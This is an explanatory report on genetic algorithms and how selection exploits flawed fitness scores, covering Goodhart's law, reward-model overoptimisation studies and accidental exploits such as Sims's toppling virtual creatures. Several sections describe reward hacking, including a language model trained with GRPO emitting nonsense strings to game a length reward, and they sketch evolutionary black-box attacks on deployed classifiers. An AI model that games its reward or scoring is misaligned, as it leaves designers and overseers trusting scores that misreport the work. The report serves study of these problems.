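# Genetic algorithms and the exploitation of fitness functions

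## What is a genetic algorithm, and what does the fitness function do?

A genetic algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem using a procedure borrowed from natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, makes new candidates from the higher-scoring ones, and repeats the cycle for many generations. The fitness function is the rule that assigns the scores. Engineers use genetic algorithms and related methods when nobody can calculate the best answer and there are too many possible answers to try one by one. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, list uses that include designing aircraft, arranging fuel in nuclear reactors, scheduling airline crews and packing pallets on trucks.

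The classic genetic algorithm comes from John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems*. Others had tried to run evolution on computers since the late 1950s, but, as Bäck and colleagues recount, weak computers and some methodological shortcomings kept the field obscure for almost three decades. Holland intended a general model of adaptation, but most people who adopted his algorithm wanted an optimiser. In *A genetic algorithm tutorial*, Whitley (1994) notes that the name has acquired both a strict sense, meaning Holland's own model, and a loose sense, meaning any population-based search that uses selection and recombination.

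### The loop

Usually only the encoding and the function that evaluates candidates in a genetic algorithm depend on the problem. The rest is generic and can be used to design bridges or schedule crews.

The encoding turns a candidate into something a program can cut up and alter, traditionally a string of bits. Ten bits can represent a control dial with 1,024 settings. A dial with 1,200 settings needs 11 bits, which make 2,048 patterns, so 848 patterns don't correspond to any setting. Somebody has to decide what score those patterns get, and Whitley counts that decision as part of designing the evaluation function.

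With an encoding in place, the algorithm generates a first population, usually at random. An evaluator (the code, simulator, model or person that computes the scores in practice) then scores each candidate. Selection picks parents, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Variation makes new candidates from those parents by crossover, which combines two of them, and by mutation, which changes one. The new candidates replace some or all of the old population, the evaluator scores them, and the cycle repeats. It stops when a candidate scores well enough, when the scores no longer rise, or when the budget runs out.

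### One generation by hand

A standard teaching problem, OneMax, asks for the string with the most ones. With eight bits there are only 256 strings and anybody can write down the best of them, so nobody needs a genetic algorithm for it. That makes it easy to check what the algorithm is doing. Take four random strings and score each by its number of ones:

| | String | Score | Score ÷ average | Chance per draw | Copies drawn |
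|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `00101101` | 4 | 1.33 | 33% | 1 |
| B | `11100110` | 5 | 1.67 | 42% | 2 |
| C | `01000010` | 2 | 0.67 | 17% | 1 |
| D | `00010000` | 1 | 0.33 | 8% | 0 |

The average score is 3. In Holland's version, each string gets a slice of a roulette wheel proportional to its score, and the algorithm spins the wheel once for every place in the pool of parents. The second numerical column gives each string's expected number of copies from four spins, and the third gives its chance on one spin. Suppose the four spins produce B twice, A once and C once, so that D drops out.

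Crossover comes next. The algorithm pairs the parents at random, picks a cut point for each pair and swaps the bits after it. In this example, it pairs B with A and cuts after the fourth bit, so `1110 0110` and `0010 1101` become `11101101`, which scores 6, and `00100110`, which scores 3. It pairs the other copy of B with C and cuts after the second bit, so `11 100110` and `01 000010` become `11000010`, which scores 3, and `01100110`, which scores 4.

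The next step is mutation. Each bit has a small chance of flipping, typically below 1 per cent according to Whitley. At exactly 1 per cent, a population of 32 bits has at least one flip in roughly one generation out of four. Suppose this is such a generation and the fourth bit of the best child flips, turning `11101101` into `11111101`, which scores 7.

The new population scores 7, 3, 3 and 4. The average has risen from 3 to 4.25 and the best score from 5 to 7. Selection raised the average from 3 to 4 by dropping D and including B twice. Crossover left the average unchanged because swapping tails moves 1s between strings without creating any, but it put six of them into one string. Mutation added the remaining 0.25 to the average.

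D, the worst string, was the only one of the four with a one in fourth position. Once D was gone, crossover could not restore that bit, and only a mutation could bring it back. Chance also contributes to such losses, because the selection wheel can pass over a good string as well as a bad one. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) treats this randomness as a property of each selection scheme that directly affects how well the algorithm performs.

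### Selection pressure

Selection pressure is how strongly a selection scheme favours high-scoring candidates over low-scoring ones as parents. Roulette-wheel selection is one way to set this pressure, but it does so rather unsteadily.

Under this fitness-proportionate selection, a candidate with score $f_i$ in a population with average score $\bar f$ has an expected $f_i/\bar f$ copies among the parents. (Whitley reserves the word "fitness" for this ratio, but it more commonly refers to the score itself.) The selection pressure therefore depends on the scores' values as well as their order. Adding 100 to every score in the toy problem leaves the order of the strings unchanged but reduces B's expected copies from 1.67 to 105/103, or about 1.02, so selection barely favours it. The pressure also weakens late in an ordinary run, when the whole population has good scores and the ratios approach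 1. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, found that proportionate selection is less effective than the alternatives at maintaining a steady pressure unless the user rescales the scores.

Rank selection sorts the population from best to worst and assigns each candidate an expected number of copies based on its rank, ignoring how far apart the scores are. In the usual linear form, the designer picks a number $c_0$ between 1 and 2. The expected number of copies is about $c_0$ for the top candidate and about $2 - c_0$ for the bottom one, and the rest fall on a straight line between them. At $c_0 = 1$, every candidate has the same chance of being copied, so there is no selection pressure.

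Tournament selection needs no sorting either. The algorithm draws a few candidates at random, takes the best of them as a parent, and repeats until it has enough parents. The number drawn, $s$, sets the pressure. A candidate from the poorer part of the population can win only if all $s$ entrants come from that part, so a share $Q$ of poorer candidates shrinks to $Q^s$ in one round of selection: a poorer half becomes a quarter with tournaments of two and a sixteenth with tournaments of four. Goldberg and Deb also proved something that is not obvious from the descriptions, namely that tournaments of two and linear ranking at $c_0 = 2$ give identical results in expectation. For the four toy strings the expected numbers of copies come out like this:

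| | Proportionate | Proportionate, 100 added to all scores | Linear rank ($c_0 = 2$) or tournament of 2 | Tournament of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (score 5) | 1.67 | 1.02 | 1.75 | 2.73 |
| A (score 4) | 1.33 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| C (score 2) | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| D (score 1) | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

(In the tournament figures, the same string can enter a tournament more than once.) A tournament only requires choosing the best entrant, so a human judge who can't give a design a numerical score can still run one.

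Elitism, which can be added to any of these schemes, copies the best candidate, or the best few, unchanged into the next generation. In the worked example, B had the top score but was not carried over, and its replacement was better only because of luck with the cut points and the mutation. With elitism, the best score can never fall from one generation to the next, as long as the evaluator always gives the same candidate the same score. The top candidate keeps its place until something outscores it, regardless of why it scored well.

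Selection pressure can also come from the choice of which candidates to remove. Whitley's Genitor algorithm makes one new candidate at a time and always removes the current worst. Goldberg and Deb calculated that the best candidates in Genitor initially multiply by a factor of at least $e$, about 2.7, per generation, even when parents are chosen without bias. More pressure brings faster results and a shorter takeover time, which Rudolph defines as the expected number of selection rounds until copies of the best candidate fill the population. The drawback is premature convergence, because a population that loses its weaker candidates also loses their useful parts, such as the fourth bit of D.

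### Relatives, old and new

Several other methods run much the same loop with different parts. Genetic programming evolves computer programs, mostly represented as trees (early work used LISP expressions), so crossover can swap a branch of one program for a branch of another. Evolution strategies, developed by Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel, work on lists of real numbers. Mutation adds a normally distributed random amount to each number, and the typical size of that step is part of the candidate, so it evolves too. The best few offspring become the next parents deterministically, without a roulette wheel. In one variant, which is elitist, parents compete with their offspring for survival. In the other, all parents die each generation, so the best score may drop for a while, which can help the population leave a dead end.

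Differential evolution gets its mutations from the population itself. Storn and Price (1997), in *Differential Evolution*, make a new list of numbers out of three existing ones chosen at random,

$$v = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3}),$$

where $F$ is a constant between 0 and 2. They then mix some of the numbers in $v$ with those of a fourth list, the target, and the mixture replaces the target only if it does better. (In their papers "better" means a lower cost, since they minimise.) A population that is still widely scattered thus takes long steps, and one that has bunched together takes short ones, with nobody having to set the step size by hand.

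These family names are only a rough guide. In 1997, Bäck and colleagues already thought the labels might mislead because people mixed parts of different methods so freely. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole field with a single loop of parent selection, variation and population update.

The candidates in that loop can now be prompts, documents or whole programs. Random changes work poorly on such material; changing one character of a program, for example, will most likely stop it from running. LLM-driven evolutionary search, the method behind Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, therefore uses a large language model (LLM) for the variation step. The model receives one or more parent programs, often with their scores and a description of the task, and writes a changed version. Its training on existing code makes sensible changes far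 more likely than senseless ones. Scoring and selection stay the same. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it, and the score determines whether the program becomes a parent.

### Nothing but the score

Whitley compares an optimisation problem to a black box with a row of control dials and a single output, a value for how well the current settings solve the problem. A genetic algorithm turns the dials and reads the value. Its selection step is, in the words of Bäck and colleagues, "based solely on the fitness values of the individuals". Clever Algorithms, a collection of programming recipes, points out that the score in OneMax gives the number of correct bits but not their positions, so selection cannot distinguish between the 56 eight-bit strings that score 5. The variation step does work on the candidate itself, and an LLM used for this step may even work from the meaning of the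 program it changes.

Much of the method's appeal is that it needs only a score for each candidate. It doesn't need a formula for the problem or a gradient (the slope that many other optimisers follow), so the score can come from a simulator, a physical experiment or someone else's software. But because selection depends on the score, anything the designer cares about that the score leaves out affects which candidates survive only by accident.

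The fitness score nearly always leaves something out, partly because evaluations need to be fast. Whitley calculates that if a single evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 of them take more than a year, and that is only enough for about 50 generations of 200 candidates. So designers replace the real test with something quicker, such as a simulation or a small sample of the situations a controller will face. Bäck and colleagues criticized traditional mathematical methods for requiring a simplified model, because the computed solution may then fail to solve the original problem. Evolution can avoid that particular simplification, but a simulator is also a model, and an evolved solution may fail in the same way if the simulator leaves out something that matters.

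### Fitness exploits

The intended goal is what the designer wants from a candidate. In the toy problem, the goal and the score coincide because the designer wants a string of ones and the score counts ones. Suppose a bug in the counting routine adds 10 to any string ending in `10`, as B and C do. Their scores jump to 15 and 12, while A and D stay at 4 and 1. C, a poor string by the designer's standard, now has a 38 per cent chance of selection on each spin of the wheel, up from 17, while A's chance falls from 33 per cent to about 13. Offspring that inherit the tail of B or C also inherit the `10` ending. The highest possible score is now 17, for `11111110`. The string the designer wanted, `11111111`, scores 8, so if a mutation produced it among neighbours that score 17, selection would most likely remove it.

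The ending `10` is a fitness exploit, a heritable feature that raises a candidate's score without serving the intended goal. Machine-learning papers call this reward hacking. Heritability matters because scores can also be wrong by luck. When an evaluator tests controllers on a handful of random situations, some mediocre controller will get easy ones and score highest, but its offspring will be tested on a new random set. Selection can accumulate features that inflate the score in every test, because offspring inherit them.

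The other half of the definition is harder to apply because it depends on what the designer wanted. A surprising solution that the designer would gladly accept is not an exploit. Designers also often discover what they wanted only when they see a candidate that scores well but lacks it. The toy case is clear, but with an evolved walking robot or a repaired program, it can be unclear whether the score was wrong or the designer had failed to imagine the solution.

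The ending `10` was an accident, because the designer had overlooked the bug and a string has no intentions. Most of the recorded cases from simulation and program repair are accidents of this kind.

The situation is different when an attacker runs the evolution using a score from somebody else's system. Suppose a company's image classifier returns a label and a confidence value. The attacker makes a population of slightly altered images, sends each one to the classifier, and uses the confidence in some wrong label as the fitness score. If the search succeeds, it produces an adversarial example, an input made to cause a wrong output. This is a black-box attack because the attacker needs only the classifier's outputs and no access to its internals. Dong and colleagues give this as the reason for using evolution against deployed models, many of which return only labels, scores or generated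 responses. The evolution works as the attacker intends, and the winning image counts as an exploit only because it fails to serve the company's goal.

An attacker may also tamper with the algorithm's inputs and let the owner run it. In the toy problem, the attacker could add a prepared fifth string to the starting population or change D's score from 1 to 50. The owner's usual selection scheme then spreads the attacker's choice through a population that the owner goes on to use. The attacker needs access to the inputs, such as through a shared archive that accepts outside candidates or through influence over the ratings.

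## Why does selection find the flaws in a score?

On paper, a designer can split any candidate's score into two parts:

$$F = V + E.$$

The evaluator returns a score $F = V + E$, where $V$ is the candidate's value for the intended goal, on the same scale as $F$, and $E$ is the error. In the buggy version of the toy problem, $V$ is the number of ones, and $E$ is 10 for strings ending in `10` and zero for the others. In a real run, nobody sees $V$ and $E$ separately. Selection acts on $F$, which can be high because of a high $V$, a high $E$ or some of both.

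### What selection does to the averages

The Price equation, from population genetics, gives the change in the average of any trait $z$ over one generation:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\overline{w\,\Delta z}}{\bar w}.$$

Here $w$ is a candidate's number of offspring and $\Delta z$ is the difference between its offspring's trait and its own. In words, the average moves by the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, plus whatever mutation and crossover change along the way. Leave the second term aside for now. Under roulette-wheel selection the expected number of offspring is proportional to the score, so putting $V$ and then $E$ in place of $z$ gives

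$$\Delta\bar V = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Cov}(V,E)}{\bar F}, \qquad \Delta\bar E = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(E)+\operatorname{Cov}(V,E)}{\bar F}.$$

The two expressions have the same form, so selection does not favor the part of the score that the designer cares about. In the toy problem with the bug, one round of selection raises the expected average value from 3 to 3.63 and the average error from 5 to 8.44. Without the bug, the average value would rise to 3.83.

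When $V$ and $E$ are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero, and average value and average error both rise, each in proportion to its own variance. The candidates improve, but by less than their scores suggest. When candidates with large errors tend to have low values, the covariance is negative. The average value falls if $\operatorname{Cov}(V,E)$ drops below $-\operatorname{Var}(V)$, which can happen only if errors vary more than values do. This is more likely late in a run, when every candidate is about as good as the search can easily make it, so $\operatorname{Var}(V)$ is small and most of the remaining differences in score are differences in error.

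Animal breeders use a simpler relation, the breeder's equation:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

$S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, $R$ is how far their offspring exceed it, and $h^2$, the heritability, is the share of the parents' difference that passes to the offspring. Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent and have equal variance, and the parents score 2 points above average, one from value and one from error. If the offspring inherit the value but not the error, because the error was luck, $h^2$ is one half and they score 1 point above average. If they inherit both, $h^2$ is 1 and they score 2 points above average. Value rises by 1 point in both cases, but the run with the heritable flaw looks twice as successful when judged by score.

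### One exploit in 10,000

Averages say little about rare candidates, and a search is a way of finding rare candidates. Suppose that for ordinary candidates $V$ and $E$ are independent standard normals (bell curves with average 0 and standard deviation 1), but that one candidate in 10,000 carries an exploit with $F = 10$ and $V = -5$. Ordinary candidates practically never score 10. Draw some number of candidates at random and keep the one with the top score:

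| Candidates drawn | Chance of at least one exploit | Average $V$ of the top-scoring ordinary candidate | Average $V$ of the winner | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | −2.2 | 8.3 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 3.1 | −5.0 | 10.0 |

With 100 candidates, the winner is nearly always an ordinary one, and about half of its score is value. More searching helps up to a few hundred candidates, where the winner's average value peaks at about 1.8. Among 100,000 candidates there are ten exploits on average, and the winner is almost surely one of them, although an ordinary candidate with a value of about 3.1 is sitting in the same sample. The last column rises all the way down. (Choosing at random among the top candidates would change these figures, and the report returns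 to that under defences.)

A designer who had compared the score with the real goal beforehand on a few hundred random candidates would most likely have seen no exploits. The exploits lower the correlation between $F$ and $V$ only from 0.71 to 0.70.

The damage depends on how common very large errors are. If the errors in this example were purely normal, more selection would always help, and candidates scoring 20 would have an average value of 10. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this result for independent $V$ and $E$. If large errors become rare faster than exponentially and $V$ has no upper limit, the average $V$ of candidates above a score threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises. If the errors have a heavy tail, with huge errors much more common than huge values, the average $V$ above the threshold falls back to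 that of an unselected candidate, because an enormous score then most likely comes from an enormous error and an ordinary value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the problem, where pushing the score further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They trace the difference to the tail of the error distribution. The 1-in-10,000 exploit is an example of the strong form because its huge error comes with a bad value, so error and value are not independent. Kwa and colleagues think independence probably fails in practice too, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that does not assume it.

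### How fast an exploit spreads

A genetic algorithm also breeds from what it finds, so a single exploit can be enough. Suppose a share $p$ of the population carries the top-scoring exploit and the algorithm uses tournaments of size $s$. Like any lower-scoring group under this scheme, the share without the exploit shrinks from $1-p$ to $(1-p)^s$ in one generation, so the share with it becomes

$$p' = 1-(1-p)^s.$$

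After $t$ generations, the share without the exploit is $(1-p_0)^{s^t}$. If the exploit starts as one copy in a population of $N$, that is close to $e^{-s^t/N}$. Count the population as full when the expected number of candidates without the exploit drops to one, so $N e^{-s^t/N} = 1$. Then $s^t = N\ln N$, and

$$t = \frac{\ln N + \ln\ln N}{\ln s}.$$

Goldberg and Deb gave the same formula in their comparison of selection schemes. For 1,000 candidates, it gives a takeover time of about 13 generations with tournaments of two and about 5 with tournaments of seven. Most of the spread happens near the end. With tournaments of two, the exploit is in about 3 per cent of the population after five generations and in 64 per cent after ten. A larger population adds little delay, since with tournaments of two the exploit takes over a million candidates in about 24 generations.

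$V$ does not appear in the formula, so a real improvement and an exploit spread at the same speed if both have the top score. Under tournament selection, a lead of 0.01 has the same effect as a lead of 10.

The calculation assumes that the exploit keeps the top score, that there is no variation and that shares follow their expected values. The last assumption matters most at the beginning. With tournaments of two and no elitism, a single copy has roughly a one-in-five chance of dying out by chance in the draws. With tournaments of seven, the probability is about one in a thousand, and elitism removes this risk. Mutation and crossover may break the exploit in some offspring, but they may also recreate it or produce a better one.

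### Four sources of error

Noise in the evaluation mostly weakens selection rather than steering it, because offspring don't inherit their parents' luck. It also inflates the winner's score. If noise and true value have equal variance, about half of the winner's lead over the average disappears on a second test. Averaging four independent tests per candidate raises the share of the lead that comes from true value from half to 80 per cent. Elitism can prolong the effect of noise if the algorithm stores a lucky score and never repeats the test, because the lucky candidate then keeps its place until another scores higher.

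A designer usually knows that a score works for ordinary candidates, but selection then produces extreme ones on which nobody has checked it. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) ran a search in which language models wrote and revised programs for 3-SAT, a logic problem in which many variables must be set to true or false at once. Testing programs on large problems takes a lot of computation, so one of their scores fitted curves to a program's results on small problems and predicted how much computation it would need at 2,000 variables.

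That score ranked one program, design 247, second out of 414, though it had been tested on problems with at most 320 variables. Its results on small problems fit a power law so closely that the score gave almost no weight to the competing exponential curve. Design 340, which had solved problems with 1,810 variables, came sixth. A combined ranking from 42 scores put design 247 in 172nd place. Design 247 may still have been a decent program, and its high rank was undeserved only because it rested on an extrapolation. The same score also guided a separate run to the fastest program that Zhang and colleagues measured, but another run using it stalled at 640 variables. A score can therefore be a good guide to most candidates and still be badly wrong about a few.

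**Omitted constraints.** A score that omits something the designer wants may do no harm until that thing competes with what the score measures. Suppose a design divides ten units of material between strength, $a$, and protection against rust, $b$, and its value is $\sqrt a + \sqrt b$, but the score measures only $a$. A population that starts at $a = 2$, $b = 8$ has a value of 4.24. As selection raises $a$, the value rises over the first three units to 4.47, at an even split, and then falls over the next five to 3.16, when no rust protection is left.

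Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that optimising a proxy with missing features can, under certain conditions, lead to an unlimited loss of value, whatever the optimisation method (cited in Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Evolved creatures in simulators often exploited something their designers had left out (see the next section).

**Credit given to the wrong unit.** The score may measure the right thing but credit it to the wrong candidate. Poultry breeders, for example, have traditionally chosen the individual birds with the best records, but *Using pooled data to estimate variance components and breeding values* explains that a hen's chance of surviving in a shared cage also depends on feather pecking and cannibalism by her cage-mates. If one hen in a cage of nine lays one extra egg because of her pecking, and each of the other eight lays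 half an egg fewer, her own record improves by 1 while the cage's total falls by 3. In the notation above, $F = 1$, $V = -3$ and $E = 4$, and selection on individual records spreads the pecking.

Geneticists call a gene's influence on a bird's own performance a direct effect and its influence on other birds an associative or social effect (*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*). Ordinary selection against mortality ignores the social effect, so it can increase a flock's mortality, according to *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers*.

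In an experiment published in 1996, Muir selected hens by family group instead of individually. He put hens with the same father together in nine-bird cages and kept or rejected each family as a group. He still looked at survival and egg numbers, but for the whole group rather than for each hen. For comparison, he kept an unselected line in single-bird cages, where no hen could peck another. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* reports that mortality in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among the unselected hens living alone.

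That comparison lacks a line selected bird by bird in the same crowded cages, so it cannot show how much worse individual selection would have done. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* recounts a closer test, in which researchers bred two lines of Japanese quail for weight at six weeks while restricting access to food. They selected one line only on each bird's direct effect and the other on an index that included its effect on the group. Over 23 rounds of selection, the second line gained about 0.52 grams per hatch. The first gained nothing, and its mortality rose by about 0.32 deaths per hatch. Both estimates are only about twice their standard errors, but a later experiment on the same population confirmed the results. A genetic algorithm can go wrong in the same way whenever its evaluator tests candidates together, for instance as simulated cars sharing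 a road, but scores each one separately.

### Goodhart's law

Writers usually call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", dates from the 1990s. This version is too strong as a general rule, because in the example with purely normal errors the measure remains useful at any level of selection.

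Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. They mention evolution as a form of selection pressure in which the states selected in one generation shape those that appear in the next.

Regressional Goodhart is the type of Goodhart effect that is unavoidable with any inexact measure, because selecting on the measure also selects on the difference between it and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest player is probably not the best.

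In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, so its readings stop tracking damage in the strongest storms. The 3-SAT score had a similar weakness, because a program's performance on small problems may not predict its performance on large ones.

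Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention on a measure, or on something connected to it, breaks the measure's link to the goal. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be longer, so picking long answers from an existing pile will pick out some informative ones. But padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. A genetic algorithm both picks candidates and alters them, so a correlation that held in the first random population may not hold after mutation.

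Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras for the reward. A bit string has no goals, so in most genetic algorithms only a human attacker can cause adversarial Goodhart. It is an open question whether the candidates can also cause it when they are AI agents.

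The mechanisms often occur together, and the hen example does not exactly match any one of them. It is closest to what Manheim and Garrabrant call an ignored additional cause, because a hen's record depends on her cage-mates as well as on her.

### Is the problem peculiar to evolution?

The table above describes a search without evolution. Best-of-$n$ sampling, a common way to improve a language model's answers, generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It amounts to a single round of selection with no offspring.

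Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022 using reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer. Asking people for enough judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by best-of-$n$ or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

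With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. To measure the amount of optimisation, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With $d$ as its square root, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d),$$

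where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. For best-of-$n$ the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more optimisation before the decline sets in. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it more than a curve drawn through known points.

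The two methods used very different amounts of divergence, but their gold scores looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score, with reinforcement learning reaching a somewhat higher peak. Independent normal noise alone cannot explain a falling gold score, for the reason given earlier. Gao and colleagues attribute the initial shortfall to regressional effects and the later decline mainly to extremal ones. Their "gold" standard was itself a model, so the study does not measure any mismatch between that model and what people want.

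*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts on the answers used in place of gold scores, so the problem persisted even without an explicit score.

The other direction concerns how much checking stands behind a score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the achievable gain that grows like

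$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\ln M$, further optimisation has no more information to work with. For best-of-$n$, $K$ is about $\ln n - 1$, so the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons behind the score. The gain itself grows very slowly. Taken at face value, the formula gives an increase of about 40 per cent for 500 times as much data.

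Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root form fitted well, though a plain logarithm did about as well for the smallest proxy. The square-root form held both for best-of-$n$ and for an idealised version of reinforcement learning that reweights existing answers without training a model. The researchers compare the process to choosing among random draws from a normal distribution with noisy feedback, which is the table's example without the exploit.

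Unlike best-of-$n$ sampling, evolution can assemble an exploit in stages. Suppose an exploit needs five separate changes and a random candidate has a one-in-ten chance of each. On average, only one candidate in 100,000 will have all five. But if each change raises the score by itself, selection can keep the first while variation produces the second, and a few dozen tries may be enough. If the changes raise the score only when all five are present, selection has no partial progress to keep and the advantage disappears. Reinforcement learning can also build on partial success, so this advantage is not unique to evolution.

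One recent comparison even favours an evolutionary method. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to give concise answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of a short correct answer, so nonsense of the right length would get full marks. The reinforcement-learning method GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for moving away from the original model. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards without any such penalty, and Qiu and colleagues saw no nonsense in its answers.

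Their explanation is that this type of evolution strategy improves the average reward of many slightly altered copies of a model, so a narrow exploit that stops working after a small change to the model scores badly. They call part of this explanation a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence, and the reward-hacking result comes from one task, tested by the method's developers. Even if they are right, a typical genetic algorithm with elitism would lack this protection, because it keeps the single best candidate however badly slightly altered versions of it score.

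## What have evolving populations exploited by accident?

For decades, people who ran evolutionary algorithms swapped stories about runs that had gone wrong in strange ways, but published few of them. In 2020, Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for first-hand accounts on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and credited the contributors of the selected stories as co-authors. Only two of the paper's four categories concern exploits: scores that did not match the designer's aim, and bugs in software or hardware. The other two cover legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations and results that resemble something in biology.

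### The wrong measurement

Karl Sims (1994), in *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, evolved populations of several hundred virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with body and controller evolving together. To get walking, he scored each creature on its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over. Some added a somersault to get a little farther.

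When a tower topples, its centre of mass lands about half the tower's height away from where it started. Over ten seconds, a 10-metre tower therefore averages about 0.5 metres per second and a 20-metre tower about 1. Any extra height raises the score, whereas legs add little to it until they move in a coordinated way. Sims fixed this by first running the simulation without friction or muscle forces until each creature had collapsed and its centre of mass had stopped sinking, and only then measuring its speed.

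Peter Krcah, using a different simulator, wanted creatures that jump as high as possible. He scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that scored well while standing still, because its centre of gravity was already high. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower scored nothing.

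Some of the new winners were again very tall, and according to their scores they jumped nearly ten times as high as before. When Krcah watched them, he saw long poles with a few large blocks on top. The pole kicked off, the top fell towards the ground, and the foot swung up into the air. This earned a high score because the new score measured the height of the block that had been lowest at the start, which was the foot. Sims had scored his jumpers on the height of the creature's lowest part. If that means whichever part is lowest at each moment, a toppling pole earns almost nothing.

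### Faults in the simulator

Sims also selected creatures for speed through simulated water, and some of the early swimmers moved impossibly fast by twitching small body parts. As Lehman and colleagues explain, the fault lay in the simulator's arithmetic. It moved the world forward in small steps using Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant within each step. The error is easiest to see for a weight on a frictionless spring, which in reality keeps its energy. Euler's method multiplies that energy at every step by

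$$1 + (h\omega)^2,$$

where $h$ is the length of the step and $\omega$ measures how fast the weight swings. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a weight with $\omega = 1$ (one swing in about six seconds) gains 1 per cent in a second. A weight with $\omega = 30$ (almost five swings a second) ends the same second with more than 5,000 times its original energy. A swimming creature is more complicated than a spring, but rapid twitching is the kind of movement for which the method creates the most energy out of nothing. The simulator that Sims eventually described in print used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adapts the step.

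Sims's jumping creatures also exploited a fault in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the fault threw it into the air. After Sims fixed such faults, creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells, selecting them for locomotion. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps partly by the number of cells, with shorter steps for larger bodies. Robots of only a few cells evolved, so the simulator used long steps. During one long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out with a strong upward force. The energy added by this error made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. Because the number of cells affected the accuracy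 of the simulation as well as the robot's body, selection could favor bodies that were simulated inaccurately. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

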